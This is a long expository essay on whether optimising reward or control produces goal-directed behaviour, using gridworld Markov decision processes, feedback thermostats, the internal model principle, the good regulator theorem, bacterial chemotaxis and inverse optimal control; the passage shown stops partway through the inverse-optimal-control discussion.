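# When optimising reward or control produces goal-directed behaviour

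## What it means for optimisation to force steering towards an outcome

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns from a numerical reward that follows its actions. Control theory is the older engineering field behind thermostats and autopilots, which keep a machine or process within limits its designers choose. Engineers in both fields optimise, which means they search many possible rules of behaviour for one that scores well on a reward or cost function. The results often look purposeful. A strong chess program wins against almost any reply, and a thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. It is natural to conclude that such a system is pursuing something and will keep pursuing it in circumstances its designers never tried.

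That conclusion rests on a chain of steps, and a later step can fail even when the earlier ones hold.

1. Designers optimised a system against some reward or cost.
2. The system performs well by that measure.
3. It therefore steers towards an outcome, which means that it brings about the same result from many starting points and despite obstacles, by varying its actions.
4. It therefore contains an internal objective, a representation of the preferred outcome that it uses to choose its actions.
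5. It will therefore keep pursuing that outcome in new conditions.

Eight cases from control theory and reinforcement learning bear on different parts of the chain.

| Case | Where it bears on the inference |
|---|---|
| Feedback controllers that hold a variable steady | From good performance to steering, and from steering to an internal objective |
| Controllers whose objective an observer infers from their behaviour | From steering to an internal objective |
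| A two-armed bandit (a slot machine with two levers) whose better arm changes | From good performance to steering, when conditions change |
| Trained agents tested after the goal moves | From an internal objective to persistence in new conditions |
| Agents that can reach many different goals | From steering to what the agent must contain |
| Optimal policies that keep options open | From good performance to steering towards particular intermediate outcomes |
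| Learners whose actions change their later training data | From what designers optimised to what counts as performing well |
| Language models trained by reinforcement learning | From good performance to an internal objective, and on to persistence |

### A grid world and its optimal table

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, and a small example contains all of its parts. *Gridworld*, a teaching page, reproduces one from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. An agent stands on one of 25 cells, arranged in five rows of five, and at each step moves one cell north, south, east or west. A move off the edge leaves it where it was and costs one point. The second cell of the top row, A, is special: whatever the agent does there, it collects 10 points and lands in the bottom row, four cells below. Other moves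 pay nothing. (The textbook version has another special cell, worth 5 points, which the arithmetic below leaves out.)

The agent's cell is the state, the four moves are the actions and the points are the reward. The full definition of a Markov decision process in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also includes the probability of each next state after each action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps from now by γ*ᵗ*. The agent's return is the sum of these discounted rewards. With γ at 0.9, ten points five steps from now are worth about 5.9.

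A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action based on what it has observed. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likens it to a feedback controller, which turns measurements into corrections. In the most general case, a policy can depend on the whole history of states and actions. The simplest kind is a table with one fixed action per state, which has 25 entries for the grid.

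Filling in the best table takes little work. From A the agent collects 10 points, walks four cells north and collects again, so the loop takes five steps and is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4. A cell *d* moves away from A is worth 0.9*ᵈ* times as much. In the top left corner, a move east leads to A and is worth 0.9 × 24.4 = 22.0. A move south is worth 17.8, and pushing once against the edge before going on to A is worth 18.8. The entry for that corner is therefore "east". Every entry comes from the same comparison, known as the Bellman equation:

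*v*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes, when the agent takes the best available action.

Grand-Clément proves that the method works for every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. Applying the right-hand side of the equation to two different guesses at the values multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, so repeated application leads from any guess to the same answer. Taking the best action in each state under that answer gives a table that no policy can beat from any starting state, even a policy that remembers its whole history. If such a policy acts once, at any point in its history, and then receives the value of the state it reaches, it can get no more than the maximum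 in the equation. The same bound holds for any number of steps, and as that number grows, the discount shrinks the contribution of everything after them towards zero. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, also note that letting a policy use its history brings no improvement here.

Optimality alone therefore requires neither memory nor planning, where planning means choosing actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. Somebody may have planned to fill in the table, but the agent that uses it makes no predictions. The table can even be filled in without a model of what each action leads to. Q-learning, one of the methods Belomestny and colleagues survey, does this by estimating the value of each action from the rewards and states that actually follow it.

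The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, the rules stay fixed and the agent observes the full state. It shows that a table exists, but not that the table is small enough to store. A complete table for chess would need an entry for every position, far more than any computer could hold, so limits on size may push a system towards planning where optimality by itself does not.

### Steering without planning

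Whether the grid agent is pursuing anything depends on the test used. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, proposes a purely behavioural one. An AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from a wide range of starting set-ups and despite many kinds of obstacle. Soares gives the example of a kitchen blender, which he credits loosely to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one threw out its oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, people would be inclined to say it had a goal, whatever mechanism produced the behaviour. Soares also claims that success at long tasks comes with this kind of wanting, but that claim is separate from the definition. Outcome-steering is the same idea without the word "wants", and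 it comes in degrees.

A table can steer by this test without any prediction at run time. The optimal table takes the agent to A from any of the 25 cells. If a gust of wind blows the agent one cell off course, the table has an entry for the cell where it lands.

Grand-Clément points out that a policy that is optimal from one starting state need not prescribe sensible actions in states the agent never visits. An agent that always starts at A passes through only five cells. Its policy could send it into the wall forever from the other twenty, and it would still earn the maximum score of 24.4. Only the stronger requirement that the agent do as well as possible from every cell forces it to head for A from everywhere in this grid.

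### Forces, favours and permits

Claims about what optimisation produces come in three strengths, which people often conflate when arguing about goal-directedness. Optimisation *forces* a property if every policy that performs well enough has it. It *favours* a property if training tends to find policies that have it, even though policies without it would score as well. It *permits* a property if at least one policy that performs well enough has it.

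To say that an agent performs "well enough", we need a numerical limit on its regret, which is the shortfall of its performance from the best achievable. Suppose the grid agent starts in a random cell, each with equal chance, so that the best possible average return is about 17.4. If we change the table's entry for the bottom right corner, seven moves from A, so that the agent pushes against the edge for ever, its return from that cell drops from 11.7 to −10. Since no optimal route from any other cell passes through the corner, the average over all 25 starts drops by only 0.87, or about 5 per cent. A standard that tolerates 6 per cent regret would count this agent as competent, although it never reaches A from that corner.

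Claims of different strengths also call for different evidence. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of force. The lookup table, for example, shows that optimal behaviour in a finite, fixed and fully observed environment does not force planning. Training a thousand agents and finding planning in all of them would be good evidence that this kind of training favours planning, but it would not show that optimal behaviour forces it. A proof can also seem to show more than it does. *Selection Theorems*, an essay on which kinds of agent selection can be expected to produce, discusses coherence theorems, which show that any strategy lacking a certain consistent form does strictly worse than some other strategy. One might expect selection to find the better strategy, other things being equal, but that is an extra assumption about evolution or training.

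### The objective in training and the objective in the agent

The word "objective" is also ambiguous in another way. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how they came about, and deontological if it scores the agent's actions directly, as when designers train a system to imitate what people do. A plainer term for a consequentialist objective is an outcome-based objective. The ten points at A are an example, since the agent collects them whatever route it took. Rewarding the agent for copying a demonstrator's moves would be a deontological objective.

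Both kinds of objective belong to the training. What the trained agent contains is a separate matter, for which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) supplies the usual terms. The base objective is the one that the training process optimises. A mesa-objective exists only if the trained system itself runs some kind of search, and it is the objective actively at work in that search. The behavioural objective is what an observer would recover by perfect inference from the system's conduct. The mesa-objective is one form of internal objective. For the grid agent, the base objective is points and the behavioural objective might well be "get to A", but there is no mesa-objective to find, only 25 entries that each name a direction. (The behavioural objective is weak evidence in any case, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function.)

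The mathematics of reinforcement learning does little to close this gap. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field has a canonical model of the environment but none of the agent. They also examine the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising expected cumulative reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. According to the analysis they cite, the hypothesis holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires a definite ranking of any two experiences. Even where the hypothesis holds, it concerns which goals a designer can write down as rewards. It does not imply that an agent trained on the reward represents the goal.

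### A habit that wins at Pong

In *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky describes an agent that looks purposeful without any such representation. The agent plays Pong, a video game in which two players bat a ball back and forth. If it learned by reinforcement, it might have no model of what would happen if it moved the paddle to a given spot, and might only be repeating what led to a win before. Because the game stays much the same, one can still say half-truthfully that the agent makes its moves because they will win. Arbital calls this pseudoconsequentialism. A rat that has learned a maze is similar, because its turns lead to the food as long as nobody moves the walls.

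When conditions stay constant, an observer may be unable to tell a habit from a plan. Changing the conditions can separate them, though imperfectly. If someone reverses the paddle controls, the habit fails, but so does a planner whose model still contains the old controls. Failure after a change therefore does not show that an agent never planned. Success is more informative, provided that training had not already covered the change.

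### Four kinds of change

A fixed table can still be optimal when the agent can see or predict the change. Suppose the ten points move back and forth between A and another cell, B, in the bottom right corner, and a lamp shows which cell currently has them. The state is now the agent's cell together with the lamp, which makes 50 combinations, and a fixed table of 50 entries is optimal again. If the points move on a timetable, a clock that the agent can see can replace the lamp.

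Without the lamp, the switch between regimes is hidden. The agent sees the same cell whether A or B gives points, so a reactive policy, which responds only to the current observation, must treat both cases alike. An agent that remembers where it last collected points can do better, provided each regime lasts long enough for the memory to be useful.

The problem is different if the points stay at A throughout training and somebody moves them once afterwards. Of two agents with identical training records, one can then follow the points to their new cell while the other walks to A, because training never rewarded either for coping with a move.

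Finally, the agent can cause the change. Each visit to A might wear it out, or the agent's moves might determine which experiences its designers use to train it next. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classifies environments partly by whether the driver of change is independent of the agent's actions (passive), depends on them (active), or both (hybrid).

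Any of the four kinds of change can be abrupt or gradual. According to *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), work on continual learning has mostly modelled change as abrupt switches between tasks. The paper instead studies gradual drift driven by a hidden parameter.

Whether an environment counts as changing or fixed depends partly on how its state is defined. In reinforcement learning, a stationary environment is one whose rules stay the same, so the expected performance of any given policy also stays constant, as *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) explains. Khetarpal and colleagues show how to rewrite a changing environment formally as a stationary one. If the rules depend on the time *t*, adding *t* to the state turns the time-varying transition probabilities into fixed probabilities over pairs of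 ordinary state and time, and the same method works for rewards. For the grid without the lamp, it can be enough to add a single hidden variable for whether A or B gives the reward.

Under this redescription, the agent no longer observes the whole state. The guarantee for a fixed table keyed to the visible cell therefore no longer holds, and the agent may have to form a belief about the hidden part from its history. If the world can change in any way at all, the redescribed problem remains unwieldy, because the best action may depend on unlimited history. Khetarpal and colleagues add that an environment that changes arbitrarily gives no consistent signal to learn from.

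A changing environment does not by itself force an agent to adapt. That depends on whether the change is hidden, whether it leaves traces in what the agent observes, and whether different situations call for different actions. Redescribing the change as a hidden variable in the state does not help with a single change after training. The location of the points can be made such a variable, but it was the same on every day of training, so no reward depended on what the agent would do if the points were elsewhere.

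## Feedback controllers that hold a variable steady

A heating controller measures only a room's temperature. It does not observe the disturbances that push the temperature off target, such as an open window or sunshine, but it still brings the temperature back. What the controller must contain to do this depends on how the disturbance varies over time, as a single equation shows.

Let *x* be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm, with time in hours. The room obeys

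*x*′ = −*x* + *u* + *d*

where *x*′ is the rate at which *x* changes, *u* is the heat that the controller adds (or removes, when *u* is negative) and *d* is a disturbance, such as sunlight through a window. Control engineers call the room and its heater the plant. Left alone, the room drifts back to its target. With no control, a steady disturbance of 10 degrees an hour leaves it 10 degrees too warm, since at that point it loses heat as fast as it gains it.

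### Proportional and integral control

The simplest controller counteracts the error in proportion to its size, *u* = −*Kx*, where *K* is the gain. The equation becomes *x*′ = −(1 + *K*)*x* + *d*, and the temperature settles at *x* = *d*/(1 + *K*). With *d* at 10 and *K* at 9, the room stays one degree too warm. A gain of 99 cuts the error to a tenth of a degree, but no finite gain removes it, because at *x* = 0 the controller would supply no cooling and the sun would warm the room again. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives the general rule that error feedback alone can shrink the error, but only with high gain. High gain turns thermometer noise into bursts of heating and cooling, and can make the temperature oscillate if the heater acts with a delay.

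An integral term removes the error. The controller keeps a running total *z* of the error, so that *z*′ = *x*, and adds −*kz* to its output. The total can stop changing only when *x* is zero, so if the room settles, it settles exactly on target for any constant *d*. With *K* = 9 and *k* = 10, it does settle. When *d* jumps from 0 to 10, the room warms by at most 0.83 of a degree and is within 0.005 of a degree of its target five hours later. By then *z* equals 1, and the integral term supplies all the cooling.

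The proportional controller is a reactive policy because its output depends only on the current reading. Adding the integral term makes it an adaptive policy. When the reading is zero, it may be cooling hard, heating or doing nothing, depending on earlier readings. It does not need to be retuned when the sun comes out.

### Disturbances that keep moving

Suppose that *d* grows at a constant rate *c*. To keep pace, *kz* must also grow at rate *c*, and since *z* grows at rate *x*, the error settles at *c*/*k*. With *c* = 1 and *k* = 10, the room stays a tenth of a degree too warm while *d* keeps growing. Removing this error requires a second integrator, which accumulates *z* just as *z* accumulates *x*. Its total can grow steadily while *x* is zero, because *z* can stay at a constant value above zero.

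To cancel a disturbance that swings back and forth, such as *d* = 10 sin *t*, the controller needs an oscillator. It stores two numbers, *p* and *q*, with *p*′ = *q* and *q*′ = −*p* + *x*, and adds −10*q* to its output. When *x* is zero, *p* and *q* keep swinging without any input, once every 6.3 hours, and cancel the disturbance. Any swing left in *x* at that frequency would make the swings of *p* and *q* grow without limit, as well-timed pushes drive a playground swing higher. This cannot happen in a stable system, so the error at that frequency must vanish.

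The table gives the long-run error in degrees, measured at its peaks for the swinging disturbances. Every controller has the proportional term with *K* = 9, and every added term has a gain of 10.

| Disturbance | Proportional only | One integrator | Two integrators | Oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *d* = *t* | grows without limit | 0.1 | 0 | grows without limit |
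| *d* = 10 sin *t* | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0 |
| *d* = 10 sin 1.1*t* | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.19 |

Adding structure to the controller helps only when the added part can produce the same kind of signal as the disturbance. The second integrator makes the error worse when the disturbance swings, and the oscillator does not help against a constant disturbance.

### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved that this match is necessary for linear systems. A controller that keeps the regulated variable exactly on target, even after small changes in the plant, must use feedback of that variable. It must also contain, inside the feedback loop, a model of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and reference signals.

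Control theorists describe those dynamics with an imaginary generator called the exosystem. A constant disturbance obeys *d*′ = 0, steady growth obeys *d*″ = 0, and the swing in the table's third row obeys *d*″ = −*d*. The designer knows the equation, which is fixed, but the starting values can be anything, so the controller doesn't need advance information about how strong the sun will be or when a swing will begin.

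Suppose the controller receives only the error and has driven it to zero. Its input then stays at zero, but its output must keep cancelling *d*. A device whose output grows or oscillates steadily with no input must contain something that generates that output. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, express this condition in two equations. When the controller's input is zero, its internal state must evolve in step with the exosystem, and its output must equal the input the plant needs to stay on target.

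Each assumption matters. A controller that measures the sunlight directly can set *u* = −*d* and hold the error at zero without memory. If the heating unit ages and delivers only 90 per cent of what the controller commands, a disturbance of 10 leaves the room one degree too warm. An integral controller with the same worn unit returns the error to zero, because *z* rises to 1.11. Requiring robustness therefore rules out calibrated cancellation but not the integrator. According to Wonham, error feedback with perfect regulation implies an internal model, and perfect regulation that survives changes in the system's parameters implies both error feedback and an internal model.

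Exactness matters even more when inferring a controller's inner structure from its performance. With a gain of 99, the proportional controller keeps the room within a tenth of a degree of its target against any disturbance between −10 and 10, however it varies. When the room is one degree too warm, for instance, the controller removes 99 degrees an hour, while the sun adds at most 10. A controller with no model of the disturbance can therefore meet any standard of competence that allows a fixed nonzero error, however small. In a real room, delays and noise limit the gain, which favours an internal model even where the task does not strictly require one.

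The remaining assumption is that the designer knows the exosystem. In the last row of the table, the disturbance swings 10 per cent faster than the oscillator, and the error returns, at 0.19. As Bin and colleagues note, the classical regulators of the 1970s cannot handle uncertainty about the exosystem, and since the mid-1990s control theorists have developed adaptive regulators to handle it.

In a nonlinear plant, the controller may have to reproduce a signal other than the disturbance. If the room responded to the square of the disturbance *d*, and *d* = sin *t*, the controller would have to cancel (1 − cos 2*t*)/2, a constant plus an oscillation at twice the disturbance's frequency. It would need an integrator and an oscillator tuned to frequency 2, and an oscillator tuned to the disturbance's frequency would not help. Bin and colleagues therefore define the internal model by the input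 that the plant requires. The general theory also needs further conditions on the plant. Ruffini (2025) points out in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that no equally strong necessity result is available without them.

Wonham also proves a version that drops linearity and uses only finite sets and functions. It assumes that the whole system ends up on target from every starting state, that the controller runs by itself while the error is zero, and that the controller's state is enough to identify the exosystem's state. Given these assumptions, the controller's state transitions faithfully copy the exosystem's. Wonham calls the intelligence that the principle captures "primitive" and leaves adaptation and learning as open questions.

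### Integral feedback in a bacterium

Engineers build integrators into controllers, and evolution has produced one too. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by chemotaxis, changing how it swims in response to nearby chemicals. When a chemical's concentration suddenly rises and stays high, the activity of the bacterium's signalling pathway changes briefly and then returns to its earlier level, which biologists call perfect adaptation. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* reports that Yi and colleagues (2000) showed that this adaptation results from an integral feedback loop.

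Molecules can integrate an error. Suppose the output *y* of a pathway drives the production of a molecule *m* at the rate *ay*, while the cell breaks the molecule down at a constant rate *b*, however much of it there is. Then *m*′ = *ay* − *b*, so *m* accumulates the difference between *y* and *b*/*a*. If *m* suppresses *y*, the only steady output is *b*/*a*, whatever the constant stimulus. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* explains that *E. coli* integrates the error by adding methyl groups to its receptors and removing them. The adaptation is robust because it depends on this part of the pathway and not on the later steps that lead to the motor.

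The bacterium's feedback holds its receptors' activity steady, not its food supply, and that steady activity is not its goal. The cell finds food by using the error that the feedback fails to remove. As it swims towards food, it meets a rising concentration, and one integrator leaves an error proportional to the rate of rise, as it did in the room. *Optimal Noise Filtering* accordingly describes the pathway as a differentiator combined with a noise filter. A second integrator would improve the regulation, but it would remove the error the cell needs when the concentration rises steadily. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, add that integral feedback guarantees a return to rest only when the input stays constant. A swimming cell keeps changing its own input, and its sensors can operate away from their resting state.

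The case is good evidence that selection can find an integrator, but weaker evidence that it must. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells, and that near-perfect adaptation may serve them well enough. If so, cells usually lack the exact adaptation that the necessity proof assumes. *E. coli* is also a simple example. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011) report in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* that most bacteria have more complex chemotaxis pathways.

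### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) predates the internal model principle and makes a much broader claim. It was meant to cover every kind of regulator, including the brain, and was not limited to linear systems. Conant and Ashby proved a far weaker result than the one in the title.

In their set-up, a system produces an event *s*, the regulator produces an event *r*, and the two events determine an outcome. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes have the lowest achievable entropy, a measure of scatter that is zero when the outcome is always the same. The regulator may choose *r* at random, with probabilities that can depend on *s*.

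The first step of the proof is to show that all the actions an optimal regulator takes in response to a given *s* lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the distribution more uneven and lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. The second step is to keep one action for each *s* and discard the rest, which doesn't change the outcome and leaves a function from the system's events to the regulator's actions. Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

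By that standard, even the optimal table for the grid world is a model of the grid. The function can also be constant. For example, suppose a pipe has low, medium or high supply pressure and a valve that is open or shut. The flow varies with the pressure when the valve is open, but is always zero when it is shut. A regulator that always keeps the valve shut therefore achieves zero entropy, the lowest possible. It satisfies the theorem, even though its "model" of the supply gives the same output, "shut", at every pressure.

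The example also shows a limit of the measure of success, because low entropy means only that the outcome is constant. Someone who wanted five litres a minute would not call the shut valve a good regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that low entropy and reaching a set of good outcomes do not always go together. They also concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, and set these aside as "unnecessarily complex", so the theorem does not cover every regulator that is good by its own measure.

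They argue that if the system's statistics drift slowly, the function must drift with them, so a time-varying system needs a time-varying model. But the valve can stay shut while the pressure drifts, because no pressure requires a different action.

### Restatements from 2025

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the slogan that a good regulator must be a model of its system, but change what counts as a model. They treat the agent and its environment as two coupled machines and define a set of good joint states. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of that set is closed, meaning that once the joint state is inside, it never leaves. An observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that the closed set pairs with it. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs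 update consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor readings, and that they always imply that the goal is met. They also prove the converse, that any agent that can be interpreted this way is a good regulator.

The theorem is for discrete time, but the heating controllers illustrate the idea. Once the integral controller has settled, each value of *z* corresponds to exactly one constant disturbance, so an observer can interpret *z* = 1 as the belief that *d* is 10. If one degree of error is acceptable, the proportional controller has a looser task, and the observer can attribute the same belief about the sun to the controller whatever the thermometer shows, namely that *d* lies between −10 and 10.

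Virgo and colleagues' own extreme case is a doorstop. It has one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, yet the theorem applies to it just as it does to a detective who eliminates suspects one by one. They accept this and call such models trivial. They also insist that the observer supplies both the goal and the beliefs, and that another observer could supply different ones. This approach repairs the theorem by making it true of all good regulators, but the theorem no longer separates those that store information about the world from those that do not.

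*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) also examines the assumptions of the control-theoretic result. If the controller brings the system to its target from every starting state, and then runs without using its inputs, the controller's dynamics are a simplified version of those of the whole system, including the plant and the controller itself. To conclude that the controller models the environment, one must also assume that each environment state corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find that assumption hard to motivate. The assumption that the controller stops using its inputs is also fragile, because a controller that works against noise and tolerates small errors must keep reacting to its inputs.

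When the assumptions hold, one can interpret the controller as a Bayesian reasoner, which updates its beliefs on evidence. It is an unusual one because its beliefs change over time but never in response to what it observes, much as a clock keeps track of the hour. The interpretation covers only the period after the error has vanished. It therefore leaves out the earlier period, when the integral controller does its actual steering by using its errors to work out how much to cool.

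Ruffini takes a third approach and measures regulation by compression. The complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a record of a constant temperature has very low complexity. Let Δ be the number of bits by which switching on the regulator lowers the record's complexity, and let *M* be the number of bits that a description of the regulator saves in describing the world. Ruffini starts from a prior that gives shorter programs more weight and proves that the probability of a particular world and regulator, given the regulated record, is at most a constant times 2^(*M* − Δ). This bound halves with every bit by which the shared information *M* falls short of Δ.

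This version covers some regulators that the internal model principle excludes. Ruffini's example is an ordinary on/off thermostat, which lets the temperature cycle within a narrow band. It has no integrator and never achieves exact regulation, but it makes the temperature record much more regular and carries some information about how rooms warm and cool. The result is still probabilistic and does not apply to every regulator. The shut valve is an exception when the supply is so turbulent that its record hardly compresses. Shutting the valve turns the record into a row of zeros, so Δ is very large, yet the instruction "keep it shut" shares almost no information with a description of the turbulence. The theorem makes such a pair improbable under the prior, although valves like this are common in practice.

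### Persistence without a plan

None of these results puts a planner inside the controller. Ruffini does speak of an objective and a planner, but only in an "as if" sense, and notes that any deterministic regulator has a policy trivially. The integral controller computes a single output from *x* and *z*. It does not work out what would happen if it cooled less, and its internal model concerns the sun and not the consequences of its own actions. (Theorems about agents that must reach many different goals do reach a model of consequences, but they start from a much harder task.)

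Whether a feedback controller has an internal objective depends on how it is built. A household thermostat stores the number 20 and compares the temperature reading with it, so it represents a preferred outcome in a minimal sense. The bacterium can steer without storing the level to which its signalling returns, because that level follows from the rates of chemical reactions, such as the ratio *b*/*a* above. An observer may still be able to recover a cost function that the controller minimises, but that would be only a behavioural objective.

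The integral controller nonetheless steers the room towards its target, even in conditions that nobody tried. It cancels a constant disturbance of 3 or 300 as exactly as one of 10, provided the heating and cooling equipment is strong enough, and it still works in a draughtier room or with a weaker heater. Its limits follow from its structure. If *d* grows steadily, a steady error remains, and if someone reverses the wiring so that a command to cool produces heat, the controller drives the room away from its target. It also depends entirely on the thermometer. If the thermometer begins to read two degrees low, the controller settles the room at two degrees too warm and holds it there against every constant disturbance.

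## Inferring an objective from a controller that works

Engineers usually start with a cost function and compute the controller that minimises it. An observer of an existing controller can try to do the reverse and infer the cost function from the controller's behaviour. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman formulated this inverse problem precisely as finding every cost function for which a given control law is optimal. How much an observer can infer from the behaviour depends on which cost functions they consider.

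### A tank that heats itself

Let *x* again be the number of degrees by which something is too warm and *u* the heat that the controller adds, and suppose that

*x*′ = *ax* + *bu*

A deviation fades on its own if *a* is negative and grows if *a* is positive. *b* is the strength of the heating and cooling unit. The controller uses proportional feedback, *u* = −*kx*. The candidate cost functions have the form *qx*² + *ru*², added up over all future time, where *q* is the weight on error and *r* > 0 is the weight on effort.

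Write *px*² for the lowest total cost from a starting error *x*. Under the best action, the cost incurred at each moment exactly balances the fall in the cost still to come:

0 = min over *u* of [ *qx*² + *ru*² + 2*px*(*ax* + *bu*) ]

This is the Bellman equation in continuous time. The bracket is smallest at *u* = −(*pb*/*r*)*x*, so the optimal gain is *k* = *pb*/*r*. Substituting this action gives the Riccati equation, *q* + 2*ap* − *p*²*b*²/*r* = 0, and replacing *p* with *rk*/*b* gives the weight on error in terms of the gain:

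*q* = *rk*(*k* − 2*a*/*b*)

For the heated room, *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, so a gain of 9 corresponds to *q* = 99*r*. The room's proportional controller therefore minimises 99*x*² + *u*² when no disturbance acts, even if its designer never considered that objective.

A tank of chemicals is harder to control when its reaction speeds up as it warms. If *a* = *b* = 1, for example, a deviation grows on its own. With feedback, *x*′ = (1 − *k*)*x*, so any gain above 1 brings the tank back to its target. But *q* is now *rk*(*k* − 2), which is negative for gains between 1 and 2. A controller with a gain of 1.5 therefore works but minimises no cost of this form in which *q* is zero or positive. The table shows why for a tank that starts one degree too warm.

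| Gain | Total squared error | Total squared effort | *q* when *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 3.125 | 15 |

With a gain of 1.5, the error lasts longer, so the controller cools for longer. Raising the gain to 2 reduces both total error and total effort, so nobody who wanted only to minimise them would choose 1.5. That gain would suit only someone who valued error for its own sake but still required the tank to return to its target.

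Kalman gives a general test for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs. Engineers find the "return difference" by cutting the feedback loop, feeding in a signal and subtracting what comes back from what went in. A stable control law is optimal if and only if the size of the return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. In the tank, this holds exactly when the gain is at least 2. At a gain of 1.5, the return difference falls to 0.5 for slow signals, so feedback doubles the effect of slow variations in the equipment when it should reduce it.

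### Admitting more costs

The conclusion about the gain of 1.5 changes if the cost may contain a cross term, meaning a term in the product of *x* and *u*. For any gain *k*, the cost (*u* + *kx*)² has such a term and is zero when *u* = −*kx* and positive otherwise. A controller with gain *k* therefore minimises this cost in every plant, even when *k* is 0.5, which lets the tank run away. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear system with memoryless feedback is optimal for some quadratic cost with a cross term. If the cost may also include derivatives of the control, the result extends to sufficiently smooth linear controllers with memory.

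If the system must return to its target, a controller is no longer automatically optimal under the cost formula built from its own gain. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) gives an example in which the state would shrink by a tenth at each step if left alone, but the controller makes it grow by a tenth. This controller incurs no cost under that formula. When the state is required to go to zero, a different controller is optimal, with a total cost of 21 times the square of the starting state.

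The cost (*u* + *kx*)² merely describes the controller, but Zanon and Bemporad also prove that every stabilising linear controller minimises a cost that is positive whenever the state or the control is not zero. For the gain of 1.5, one such cost is ¼*x*² + (*x* + *u*)². In this tank *x* + *u* is *x*′, so the cost penalises error and rapid changes of temperature. A chemist might well care about both, and the controller that looked wasteful is optimal for that chemist.

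A gain of 3 also fits the chemist's kind of cost, with different weights. It minimises both 3*x*² + *u*² and 4*x*² + (*x*′)². The difference between the two costs is 2*xx*′, the rate at which *x*² changes, and this difference adds up to the same total on every path from a given start back to the target. An observer therefore couldn't tell from the tank's behaviour, however long they watched, whether its designer wanted to save energy or avoid sudden cooling.

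With more variables, the ambiguity remains even if the observer allows no cross terms. A quadratic weighting of ten state variables has 55 free numbers, while the feedback law for a single actuator has only ten. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) notes that optimal trajectories do not, in general, determine the state weights.

Zanon and Bemporad compute a cost from an existing controller for use in model predictive control, where a planner predicts the results of possible actions at each step and carries out the start of the sequence with the lowest cost. Engineers who already have a well-tuned linear controller may want a planner that behaves identically until it meets a constraint, such as the maximum power of the cooler. Infinitely many costs would produce this match, but the choice affects how the planner departs from the old controller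 when a constraint takes effect. Two planners with different internal objectives can therefore behave identically until a constraint takes effect.

### Watching the same agent in several environments

Inverse reinforcement learning is the corresponding problem in Markov decision processes, where an observer tries to recover the reward from a policy. In the grid world, rewards of zero make every policy optimal, and multiplying all the points by 100 leaves the best table unchanged. The observer can also choose any number Φ for each cell and add γΦ(next cell) − Φ(current cell) to the reward for every move. Over a whole run these additions sum to −Φ(starting cell), which the policy can't affect. A reward of one point for each move that agrees with the table, and nothing for any other, makes the table optimal just by describing it, as (*u* + *kx*)² does for the controller.

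A second environment can distinguish between objectives that explain the behaviour in the first equally well. Suppose someone doubles the strength of the tank's cooler, so that *b* = 2, and the designer chooses the best gain again. The best gain is about 2.3 if the designer is minimising 3*x*² + *u*², and 1.5 if the designer is minimising 4*x*² + (*x*′)². An observer can therefore identify which of the two costs the designer is using from a single observation of the new gain.

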